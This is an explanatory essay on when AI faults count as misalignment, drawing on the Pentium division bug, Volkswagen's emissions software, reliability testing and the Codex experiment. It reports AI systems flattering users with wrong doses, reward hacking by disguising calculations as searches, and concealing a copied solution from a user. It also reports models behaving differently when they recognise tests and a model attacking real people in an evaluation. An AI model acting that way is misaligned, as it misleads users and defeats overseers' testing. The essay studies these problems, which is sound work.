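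Karnofsky thought that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but would have no reason to trick anyone. He considered it a category error to say that a tool wanted something. He counted Google Search, Siri and the chess program Rybka as tools and argued that even an AI with general intelligence could work the same way. He thought this would be much safer than building an agent with carefully designed goals. Even if 100 leading experts had checked the agent's design, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome at more than 90%.

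Critics replied that plenty of software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because waiting for a person would take too long. The critics also doubted that reporting was harmless. A plan for a hard problem may rest on billions of calculations, so the program has to choose what to show the user and how to explain it. To do this well, it needs a model of the user and some measure of a good explanation. If the measure is how pleased the user is, the program will favour a pleasing explanation over an accurate one.

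That objection fits the deferential model closely. As a chatbot, it resembles one of Karnofsky's tools because it only displays text, yet it still misleads the user. Karnofsky's argument relied on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the report. With Google Maps, they can print the score of every route and compare them with what appears on the screen. A language model has no list of scored dosing rates. It produces the report directly, after training that partly depended on how much people liked its reports. Connecting the model to a hospital's ordering system would turn it from a tool into an agent without changing its weights, so the distinction depends more on how people use a model than on what it has learned.

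Known structure is a more useful feature because it affects what investigators can find out. Anyone with access to the hospital database can find the outdated entry and explain the error. Nobody can look up an entry in the two language models, so their identical answers of 1,400 mg don't show what caused the error. But a fault doesn't become an alignment problem just because its cause is obscure. AlphaGo Zero is also a neural network that nobody can read like a table, and people call its bad moves weak play. If researchers learned to read the deferential model's weights easily, the model would still defer to users, though this would be easier to prove.

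### An exact measure of success

AlphaGo Zero also differs from GPT-3 in what its training rewarded. Its developers wanted it to win, and a short program can apply the rules of Go to score every game. Researchers divide the alignment of trained systems into outer alignment, which concerns whether the training rewards what people want, and inner alignment, which concerns whether the resulting system pursues what the training rewarded. Outer alignment is hardly a problem for Go, but it is for health advice, because no simple program can check whether a reply was the best one available. Researchers call tasks like this fuzzy. To train a model on them, developers have to rely on demonstrations and human judgments, which match what the developers want only imperfectly.

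The deferential model's fault plausibly came from such judgments, even though a dosing rate is exact and a program could have checked the model's answers against current guidance. Developers may not use an exact measure in training even when one exists. In this case, they may have asked raters to judge whole conversations, in which accuracy was only one of many things that made a good impression.

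Many fuzzy tasks also produce faults that people consider ordinary. Nobody can write down exactly what counts as junk mail, so developers train spam filters on messages that people have labelled. When a filter hides a wedding invitation, the recipient is more likely to call it an error than misalignment.

Critics of the comparison with Go have argued that even a perfect measure of success leaves inner alignment unsettled, because many different internal procedures could win the same training games and then behave differently in situations that training never covered. This hardly matters in noughts and crosses, where a system soon reaches perfect play and has nothing more to learn. In open-ended real-world work, a system can keep becoming more capable, and the procedure it happened to learn matters more as its capability grows. Go lies in between, and one critic thought its exact place would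 depend on the training method.

An exact measure therefore removes one source of misalignment, a mismatch between what people want and what they reward. Knowing that developers trained a system with such a measure can make some explanations of a fault more likely than others, but it can't replace examining the fault itself.

### Ability that goes unused

Some prompts appeared to bring out medical knowledge that GPT-3 didn't use when people asked it ordinary questions. A calculator seems to have no such gap between what it can do and what it does, since rewording 15 × 70 won't produce a better answer.

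Leike's definition depends on this gap between what a system does and what it could have done. Calculators and Go programs can have such a gap too, but nobody concludes that they are misaligned. Many cheap calculators work from left to right, so typing 2 + 3 × 4 gives 20, although the usual rules of arithmetic give 14. Typing 3 × 4 + 2 on the same calculator gives 14. A Go program generally plays better with more time to search, so one that loses a fast game could often have found better moves at a slower setting.

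These systems differ in what has to change for them to do better. The Go program needs more computation. The calculator needs different keystrokes, because 20 is the correct result of 2 + 3 × 4 under its rules. The deferential model does better, with no extra time, when only the user's apparent belief about the rate changes. Both times, the user asks for the dose of the same drug for the same patient.

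### Answers that people can't check

Leike is most interested in the hard problem of alignment, which *What is the alignment problem?* describes as how to align systems on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate. As AI progresses, it can take on harder tasks, but the range of tasks that people understand stays the same. Human feedback then becomes a poor guide for training, because raters can't check everything a system does and the system might fool them in ways that are hard to detect. Leike also expects the stakes to be highest for these tasks, because there will be strong economic pressure to hand them to systems that do them better than people.

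A task is sometimes easier to evaluate as a whole than step by step. A Go champion may be unable to tell whether one of AlphaGo Zero's moves was good, but anyone who knows the rules can work out who won the game. A computer-generated proof may be too long for any mathematician to read, but a short program can check the whole proof. Health advice often can't be checked this way, because a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, and one who takes bad advice may not find out for years.

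Even so, a failure can be easy to check and still look like misalignment. Anyone with the current guidance could show in a few minutes that the deferential model's answer is wrong. Other answers are very hard to check but raise no question about aims. Nobody can yet compare a climate projection for 2100 with the weather that year, but if it turns out to be wrong, scientists will presumably look for a physical process that the climate model left out or misrepresented.

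Checking has more effect on whether a fault survives training, because raters can mark down only the errors they recognise. Researchers have proposed studying this through sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. For example, people without medical training might try to get the best health advice they can from a model, perhaps by asking it to explain technical terms. Doctors would then judge how close the answers came to expert advice, which the people training the model could not do.

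### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, sometimes got simple divisions wrong. In *details of FDIV bug in Pentium* (1994), Tim Coe described using the Windows calculator on a Pentium computer to divide 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiply the result by 3,145,727. This should have returned the original number, but Coe got 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. The computer had calculated the quotient as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, an error of roughly one part in 16,000. In an introduction to Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Andrew Schulman reported doing the same division on a cheap pocket calculator and getting 1.3338204, which is correct to all eight digits.

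The Pentium used a form of long division that produced the quotient one digit at a time in base 4. At each step, the chip looked up the next digit in a table, which could supply −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The negative digits let it correct for an earlier digit that was slightly too large. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains the idea with decimal numbers. Someone who starts a quotient of 29 with 3 instead of 2 can follow it with −1, because 3 × 10 − 1 is also 29. Five entries in the Pentium's table contained 0 instead of 2. When the chip reached one of them, it subtracted nothing instead of twice the divisor, and that error was too large for later digits to correct.

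The chip reached those entries only for certain divisors. According to Pratt's *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (2005), the divisor had to fall just below 1.125, 1.3125, 1.5, 1.6875 or 1.875 when scaled by a power of 2 to lie between 1 and 2. Coe's divisor scales to 1.4999995. Most divisions by numbers in these narrow ranges still came out right. Only about one in 9 billion random pairs of numbers produced an error.

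Intel discovered the fault in its own tests in May 1994, considered it trivial and quietly corrected the design. A few months later Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, found it independently and told others. Intel estimated that an average user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years. But people don't choose the numbers they divide at random. When Pratt subtracted a millionth from whole numbers below 100 and divided the results by one another, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy, but in December it agreed to replace everyone's chip, at a cost of $475 million.

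People called the Pentium's division fault a defect, and it would be strange to ask what the chip had been trying to achieve. Several of the features discussed so far don't explain why. The fault reached customers even though division has an exact answer and the industry standard for the chip's arithmetic required results to be accurate to the last digit. Anyone could have checked a quotient with a pocket calculator, but hardly anyone had a reason to suspect an error.

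Knowing the chip's structure did not prevent the fault either, since Intel's own engineers had misunderstood the table they designed. Pratt notes that tests will not catch a missing entry if engineers wrongly believe that the chip can never reach it. Intel blamed a script that had failed to copy five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* reconstructs the table from photographs of the circuit. It reports that 16 entries were missing, 11 of them harmlessly, and attributes this to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. The simple structure did make it possible to explain the fault afterwards. Coe worked out the division method from wrong answers alone and built a model that predicted most of the other wrong answers.

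Unused ability gives the most awkward result, because Leike's definition, taken literally, makes the Pentium bug an alignment failure. The chip could do the divisions that it got wrong. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler devised a workaround in which a program detects a risky divisor and multiplies both numbers by the same constant before dividing. Multiplying Coe's numbers by 15/16, for example, leaves the quotient unchanged but moves the divisor to about 1.406, safely away from all five danger points. With this precaution, the chip never makes the error, even though its table is still faulty.

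Very few people would accept that conclusion, and a comparison with the deferential model suggests why. The Pentium's errors depended on the binary digits of the numbers, so predicting them required a model of the table. The deferential model's errors depend on what the user seems to believe. If one user insists on 20 mg per kg and another on 25, it may give each the figure they proposed. We can predict both answers from the rule "agree with the user", without knowing anything about the model's weights.

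A simple pattern in a system's errors is not enough to establish an aim, though. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high has such a pattern, but it is only a fixed offset. The deferential model's errors share an outcome, which it reaches with different figures, and perhaps different arguments, for different users. On this view, the gap between ability and behaviour suggests misalignment when the failures lead to a recognisable outcome that nobody asked for. The distinction is one of degree, and a habit learned in training could look much the same as an aim.

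### A search engine that sells advertising

A search engine that sells advertising can fail its users without being defective. Brin and Page argued against this business model early on, in an appendix to their paper on Google, as Deceptive Design's web page about the paper points out (*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, 2023). Leike's examples of misalignment include a similar case, in which a viewer has to watch an advertisement before a music video.

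Suppose a search engine ranks pages by the formula

score = relevance + w × payment,

where relevance and payment both run from 0 to 1 and the company chooses w. Someone searches for the dose of the drug from the earlier example. The current guidance has a relevance of 0.9, and its publisher pays nothing. An old handbook that still gives 20 mg per kg has a relevance of 0.5, and its seller pays the maximum. If w is 0, the guidance comes first by 0.9 to 0.5. If w is 0.5, the handbook scores 1.0 and moves ahead of it.

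The engine calculates correctly both times. Its engineers understand the formula, advertising revenue gives the company an exact measure of success, and the software isn't searching for ways to mislead anyone. A reader who trusts the top result still arrives at 1,400 mg. If paid results aren't labelled, the reader would have to know how the page would have looked with w set to 0 to detect the problem.

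The engine could serve the reader better, since the same software would put the guidance first if somebody changed w, but it already does what the company designed it to do. Whether this unused ability counts as a failure therefore depends on whose intentions matter. A recognisable outcome also isn't sufficient for misalignment in Carlsmith's sense. The engine's results consistently favour advertisers, but they aren't misaligned in his sense because the designers intended this.

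It is reasonable to call such an engine misaligned with its users' interests, and it could fit the social sense of alignment that Jha and colleagues describe. But the conflict is between the users and the company, which can end it by changing one number. A language model could produce the same result with no such number to change. If its training data contained many of one drug company's brochures, it might come to favour that company's products without anyone intending it. The patient would be no better off than the reader of the old handbook, but investigators would first have to establish that the preference existed and then find its source.

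### A language model with a calculator and a search tool

Current language models often have access to calculators and search engines, which can prevent some capability failures and make others easier to explain. The uninformed model could use a search tool to find the current rate and a calculator to multiply it by 70. If the search tool returned the old handbook first, the model might still answer 1,400 mg, but investigators could trace the figure to the handbook.

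They also make a new kind of fault possible. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes calculator hacking, which appeared in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI classes this as misalignment, specifically reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what developers wanted the reward to encourage. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had a higher rate than any other misaligned behaviour in the GPT-5 models that OpenAI studied.

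The behaviour was still present several models later. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had forecast a rate of 1.7 by having the model answer earlier users' messages in a simulated setting, and they attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulation and the real service.

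In a case like this, the sum may be correct. A pocket calculator can't have the same fault, because it gives no account of how it reached its answer. A training signal based only on the final number would miss the problem, as would a user who checked the number by hand. The graders that Williams and colleagues used to detect misaligned behaviour could read the model's full reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see.

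Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, since a model that can do sums through a browser can presumably also describe doing so. It is less clear that the model meant to deceive anyone. It may have learned only that using the browser tended to earn reward, without distinguishing a search from a calculation. The behaviour would still be misaligned by Leike's definition, and by Shah and colleagues' fuller definition if it did harm, because neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

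The table below compares these systems. None of its columns separates the language models from all of the other machines.

| System | Finds new ways to reach a goal | People understand how it works | Exact measure of success | Could do better without repair or retraining | People can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely, as with 2 + 3 × 4 | Yes |
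| Pentium with the division bug | No | Yes, though Intel misunderstood its table | Yes | Yes, after rescaling the numbers | Yes, if they suspect an error |
| Advertising-funded search engine | No | Yes, inside the company | For revenue, but not for usefulness | Yes for users, no for the company | Partly |
| AlphaGo Zero | Only on the board | The training, but not the network in detail | Yes, winning | Yes, with more time to search | The result of a game, but not every move |
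| GPT-3 giving health advice | Unclear | The training, but not the network in detail | No | Probably, with a better prompt | Often not |
| Current model with a calculator and a search tool | Often, when working as an agent | The tools, but not the network in detail | For some tasks | Sometimes | Sums, but often not its account of what it did |

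## What reliability testing assumes and when it stops working

Engineers can measure how often a system fails without knowing why it fails, so the same method works on a calculator chip, a Go program or a language model. They write a specification, test the system in a sample of the conditions in which people will use it, and count the failures. Then they fix what they can and test again. For a hospital's dosing assistant, the specification might require every dose it recommends to follow current guidance, and each test might pair a question about one patient with the correct dose.

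### The rule of three

Passing every test doesn't show that a system never fails. If the assistant fails on a fraction p of questions, and each test is independent of the others, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system has no failures in n independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, so a hospital that asks 100,000 dosing questions a year could still get about 100 wrong answers. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure.

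A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%. Engineers who fix the fault can't simply discard that failure, because they ran the tests on the old version. In a database, they may be able to show that correcting one entry didn't change the others. Retraining a language model changes weights that affect many of its answers, so the earlier results may no longer apply. For example, when Chen and colleagues retrained GPT-4o-mini to refuse false requests, the retrained model also failed to comply with some sensible ones.

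The bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble actual use. Three thousand rewordings of one question about one drug are not independent, and may provide little more evidence than a single test. Suppose also that 2% of the hospital's users propose a wrong rate and the deferential model always repeats it. Three thousand neutral questions would produce no failures and a bound of 0.1%, but the failure rate in use would be 2%. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error from the Pentium bug, a tester would have needed about 27 billion divisions of random pairs of numbers, but only about 1,200 with the kind of numbers that Pratt tried.

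The rule also assumes that a system doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it. This is true of a pocket calculator because the keystrokes for 15 × 70 are the same in a laboratory and a clinic. A language model receives far more information, and some of it may differ between tests and use. A test might use an invented patient record that is unusually tidy, or name a hospital that doesn't exist.

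### Bugs in the specification

Even good tests can miss a fault if the specification is wrong. An implementation bug makes a system depart from its specification, as the missing table entries did in the Pentium. With a specification bug, the system follows a specification that is mistaken or incomplete. Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) gives a real example, in which a stationary delivery robot blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a street crossing. The specification left out this danger because nobody had thought that a robot could endanger people by doing nothing. The article's author is an engineer who helped create coverage-driven verification, the standard method of checking chip designs, which developers of self-driving cars also use. In the author's experience, specification bugs end projects and kill people far more often than implementation bugs do.

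A system can therefore be perfectly reliable and still hurt someone. Nancy Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argues that neither safety nor security is the same as reliability. Leveson's lecture slides give the example of battery fires on the Boeing 787. Software shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, and smoke could not be redirected out of the cabin. The software met all its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

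An unreliable system can also be safe. A dosing assistant that crashes on half of all questions is very unreliable, but it may harm nobody if doctors then look up the dose themselves. Leveson's book on the subject concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A reliability specialist who quotes this line in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* accepts that a system can have one without the other, but still believes, after more than 30 years in the field, that the two are correlated.

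The rule of three bounds only how often a system departs from the specification its testers used, so it does not bound how often errors in the outdated hospital database harm patients. If the specification only requires the database to return the rate in its table, the database meets it on every query, and a million clean tests would not reveal that the rate is wrong.

### Misalignment as a kind of bug

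The Foretellix article argues that engineers can find and fix most of the misalignment seen today with this cycle of specifying, testing and repairing. Its main example is Med-AI, an imaginary future system that diagnoses patients, manages their treatment and calls in a doctor when necessary. If Med-AI fails to diagnose a rare disease because its training never included that disease, it has an implementation bug and is not misaligned. If it marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because that raises its reward, and nobody said or implied that this was wrong, it is misaligned and the cause is a specification bug. The team can add the missing requirement and test for it.

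Other cases look more sinister than they are. Med-AI might be careful when a doctor is watching and cut corners when no doctor is there. In the article's example, it does this because the training cases with a doctor present happened to be the more severe ones. Developers wanted Med-AI to be careful with severe cases, but it learned to be careful around doctors. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal nobody intended.

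The two rules lead to different behaviour mainly when a severe case arises with no doctor present. If that happens once in 1,000 cases, 3,000 randomly chosen tests will include only about three. In coverage-driven verification, testers vary severity and supervision separately and create cases for each combination. They might run 500 severe cases without a doctor, which would expose the fault quickly, and then add similar cases to the training data.

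The article then considers cases in which Med-AI knows more about what it is doing. It might prescribe an overpriced treatment because its reward favours expensive ones, while sincerely believing its own medical justification. It might knowingly break a rule against cutting corners because the reward for doing so is high enough. It might also hide the violation wherever it expects someone to check. The author thinks testers can often catch even hidden violations by trying many unusual situations in which Med-AI saw no reason to hide anything.

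The exception is strategic deception, in which Med-AI recognises tests, adapts its behaviour to them, and has an unintended objective that lasts from one task to the next. The author doesn't consider this bug-like and is much less confident that verification methods can help with it.

The deferential model's fault is easy to classify as a bug. If its specification never mentioned users who propose wrong rates, it has a specification bug. If the specification clearly required accuracy but training included too few confident users, it has an implementation bug. The retraining experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that developers can fix this type of fault.

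The claim about "most" misalignment is harder to assess because the author hasn't counted cases. The article instead compares its categories with Anthropic's safety report on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The simplest kinds of misalignment don't appear there clearly, perhaps because developers remove them before publishing. In the more prominent cases, the model knew an action was unwanted and took it anyway. In a business simulation, it refused in writing to join a price-fixing scheme while privately planning to match the cartel's prices. A coding agent found a finished solution in a project's history, used it and left this out of its report to the user.

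Evaluators found these behaviours, which supports the claim that testing can detect them. But the evaluators could read the model's private reasoning and, in the coding case, use tools for interpreting its internal activity, so ordinary tests of its answers might have missed the behaviours. The examples are weaker evidence that developers can fix such behaviour. The same engineer's earlier Foretellix post, *Coverage-driven alignment*, describes the case for applying these methods to AI training as reasoning by analogy.

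### Testing without an adversary

In Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety, Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that where there is no adversary, as with mistakes, standard safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce the risk. They expect it to work about as well on AI systems' mistakes as on people's, so they leave mistakes out of their plan. But they consider only harm that would significantly damage humanity, and they acknowledge that human mistakes rarely cause such harm partly because the threshold is so high. An overdose for one patient is far below that threshold, so their argument gives a hospital little reassurance about the uninformed model.

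Their line between adversaries and mistakes also leaves out the deferential model, which is misaligned under their broad definition but isn't working against anyone. Testers can expose its fault by including confident users in the tests. The value of reliability testing seems to depend more on whether a system adapts to the tests than on whether it is misaligned.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should think of AI as a normal technology rather than as something humanlike. They say this view leads to fundamentally different conclusions about how to reduce risks, including misalignment. They oppose drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI, which they think would make things worse. For catastrophic risks, they generally favour resilience,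 which roughly means the ability to limit damage and recover from it. In slides on the same project, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades and describes preparation for catastrophic risks as unfinished but on track.

For the hospital, resilience might mean installing pharmacy software that checks every order against current guidance and the patient's weight. The software would stop an order for 1,400 mg whether the figure came from an old table, ignorance, deference or deliberate deception. This is an advantage over approaches that require someone to diagnose the fault correctly first. But it works only where there is an independent way to check the answer, and much of the concern about advanced AI is about tasks that lack one.

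*AI is not normal technology* also questions the premise, arguing that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, though it allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities. Their forecast therefore leaves room for unlikely but much worse outcomes, which are often what safety engineers worry about most.

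### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness may try to appear harmless in tests and behave differently once people are using it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026),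 an account of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer or action, that evaluators were reading it.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses in its own audits. An investigator reviews each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about in which direction those choices changed, or by how much.

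Figures like these can weaken the rule of three considerably. Suppose a dosing assistant passes 3,000 tests but recognises a fraction a of them. Only n(1 − a) tests show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, so the bound for that behaviour becomes

3 / [n(1 − a)].

If the assistant recognises 96% of the tests, only 120 remain, and the upper bound on its failure rate when it thinks the patient is real rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. If it recognises 43%, 1,710 remain and the bound is about 0.18%. If it recognises every test, the clean results place no limit on that failure rate.

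This calculation assumes that the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical, and the 96% figure is probably too high to use directly. A model that considers whether it is being tested may conclude that it isn't, and a routine dosing question offers fewer clues than an elaborate safety scenario. But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

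There is some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes experiments in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed the passages of its reasoning where it recognised a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports an even simpler comparison. The task gave models an opportunity to cheat, and in half of the comparison the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A tester who saw only the version with the extra line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The result comes from one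 environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective improved its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect one made them worse.

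These findings may be consistent with each other. The line that peralice added announced a test and also stated that it measured behaviour. Fable 5.2 may have acted differently because the line revealed what the testers were looking for. If so, the share of tests that a model recognises is a crude guide to how misleading the results are. It would be better to track the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use directly, as OpenAI has begun to do. That requires someone to notice the failures in use, which is hardest for the failures that a deceptive model would hide.

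Evaluation awareness also makes progress hard to interpret, because a lower failure count could result from better training or from a model's awareness of being evaluated. AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested in one set of experiments, and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about which explanation accounts for the improvement.

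Failures in a test remain informative even when the model says it recognised the test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model concludes about whether the situation is simulated.

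In the discussion of *When is misalignment just a bug?*, one reader argued that the only difference between situations that matters with a sufficiently capable deceptive model is whether they are tests, and that testers by definition have great difficulty creating a situation that is not a test. The engineer replied that a model has to infer whether it is being tested from many separate cues, so testers can measure how easily their cases can be told apart from real ones and make them more alike. They can also take versions of the model saved earlier in training and compare its behaviour in pairs of cases that differ only in signs of oversight. This method might catch deception while it is still developing, but the engineer conceded that it would fail if deception appeared all at once or if the early versions could already recognise the comparison.

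### Volkswagen's emissions software

A program doesn't need to be intelligent to behave differently in a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected the official emissions test. The software used inputs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the test, it ran the emissions controls fully. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

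The rule of three does not work under these conditions. Three thousand clean laboratory tests would have put no limit on how often the cars exceeded the standard on the road, because every test triggered the special behaviour. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. One model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit. The software could not tell these drives from ordinary ones, so the results reflected normal use.

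People at Volkswagen had chosen to make the software behave well only in tests. Investigators wanted to know who had approved it, and had no reason to ask about the software's own aims. Its behaviour went badly against the interests of regulators and the public, but it was not misaligned under Carlsmith's definition, because it did what its designers intended. If a language model learned to behave well only in tests, the test results could look the same, but the explanation would be quite different because nobody would have intended the behaviour.

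Volkswagen's software is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a fault becomes an alignment problem when testing no longer measures it. Rare faults are another, because no hospital could run enough tests to rule out an error that occurs once in 9 billion questions, and that alone wouldn't make the error an alignment problem. The criterion also excludes some behaviours that are misaligned by Leike's definition. Testers can easily measure the deferential model's fault once they include confident users, and OpenAI could count cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses.

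The criterion would also make the label depend on the testers' skill. If they built cases realistic enough that the model couldn't recognise them as tests, its alignment problem would then count as an ordinary fault, even though the model hadn't changed.

This criterion works better as a guide to what evidence people need. When a system behaves differently in tests, running more tests of the same kind adds very little, and investigators have to look at real use, the system's reasoning or its internal activity. A narrower criterion could count a fault as misalignment if the system learned to respond to signs of testing and nobody intended it to. That would separate a deceptive language model from Volkswagen's software, but testers would need to know where the behaviour came from and who wanted it, which they can't learn from a failure rate.

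## Experiments in which a model can do the task but does not

A single failure rate gives little evidence about why a model fails, so researchers can learn more by comparing two. They measure how often the model fails in the problematic situation, change something that shouldn't affect its ability, and measure again. If the model now fails much less often, it probably had the ability all along.

### The Codex experiment

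This method goes back to an appendix of *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the Codex paper that Leike cites. Codex was OpenAI's model for writing code, and its descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wanted to apply Christiano's idea of intent alignment, but it was unclear whether a model like Codex had intentions, so they looked for conditions that an experiment could check.

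"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" calls a model intent misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. If it can't output A, it is merely incompetent.

"Capable" includes hidden ability, and the paper gives two ways to demonstrate it. Researchers can get the model to do the task by changing the prompt, by editing the network, or by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used. Or they can find another task that the model can do and that nobody could do without the ability in question. For example, a model that gives the right total dose for patients of every weight presumably knows the rate per kilogram. (Critics of the definition doubted that outsiders can ever be sure of this. The model might have memorised a table of doses by weight and never worked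 with the rate at all.)

The experiment used 158 short Python problems with automatic tests. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote solutions containing a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character. Some prompts showed Codex three solved examples, either all correct or all buggy, and then a new problem. Others had no examples, or included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

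Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing the model to write correct code helped only a little. Even with no examples in the prompt, Codex did significantly worse than after correct examples.

This is unsurprising because Codex learned to continue files from public code repositories, where buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code. Rohin Shah suggested in a newsletter on alignment research that the gap grew with model size because larger models were better at picking up this pattern.

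Codex performed well after correct examples, which supported the claim that it could write better code. But the researchers didn't test the other condition, that it could tell what the user wanted. They assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to detect an instruction to write correct code.

They also considered a rival explanation, that the buggy examples were so unlike the training data that Codex couldn't write good code after seeing them. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, because public repositories contain plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug.

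### What each number would show

In a hypothetical fuller version of the test, a coding model attempts the same 100 problems twice, solving 82 after clean examples and 60 after buggy ones. To check whether it understands what users want, the testers then show it the 100 buggy prompts from programmers who want working code, along with 100 from teachers who want faulty code for a debugging exercise. The model correctly identifies what the user wants in 90 prompts of each kind.

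The score of 82 is evidence that the model can write working code for most of these problems, and the score of 60 shows that it often doesn't. It must have solved at least 22 problems only after clean examples. The 90% accuracy is evidence that it can tell which users want working code. Even if all ten of the programmers' prompts that it misread were among those 22 problems, at least 12 failures would remain in which the model could have written working code and could tell that the user wanted it.

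The model may be unable to solve the 18 problems it failed after clean examples. If it had solved 60 problems both times, the experiment would have given no sign of unused ability. If it had identified users' wishes only half the time, no better than chance, the drop from 82 to 60 might have come from misunderstanding what they wanted.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can sometimes solve a problem by luck. Codex solved 28.8% of a similar set of problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% at least once in 100 attempts. On one problem, each attempt had a 0.5% chance of passing, which gives a 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If one lucky success were enough to make a model "capable", almost any failure could count as misalignment, so testers need to repeat both halves of the experiment and compare the averages.

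A user who wants working code may also want it to be short and easy to read. If clean examples led a model to write code that had fewer bugs but was three times as long, the user might not prefer it. Testers then have to show that the model could have done better overall, which is harder than showing that it could have avoided a bug.

The same test applies to the deferential model. Its answers to neutral questions meet the first condition. Testers would still have to check whether it can distinguish a user who wants the correct dose from one who wants a calculation using 20. If it can, they could largely rule out that it took "the rate is surely 20" as an instruction. They still wouldn't know whether it was seeking approval or giving too much weight to the user's opinion.

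### Whether Codex did what it was built to do

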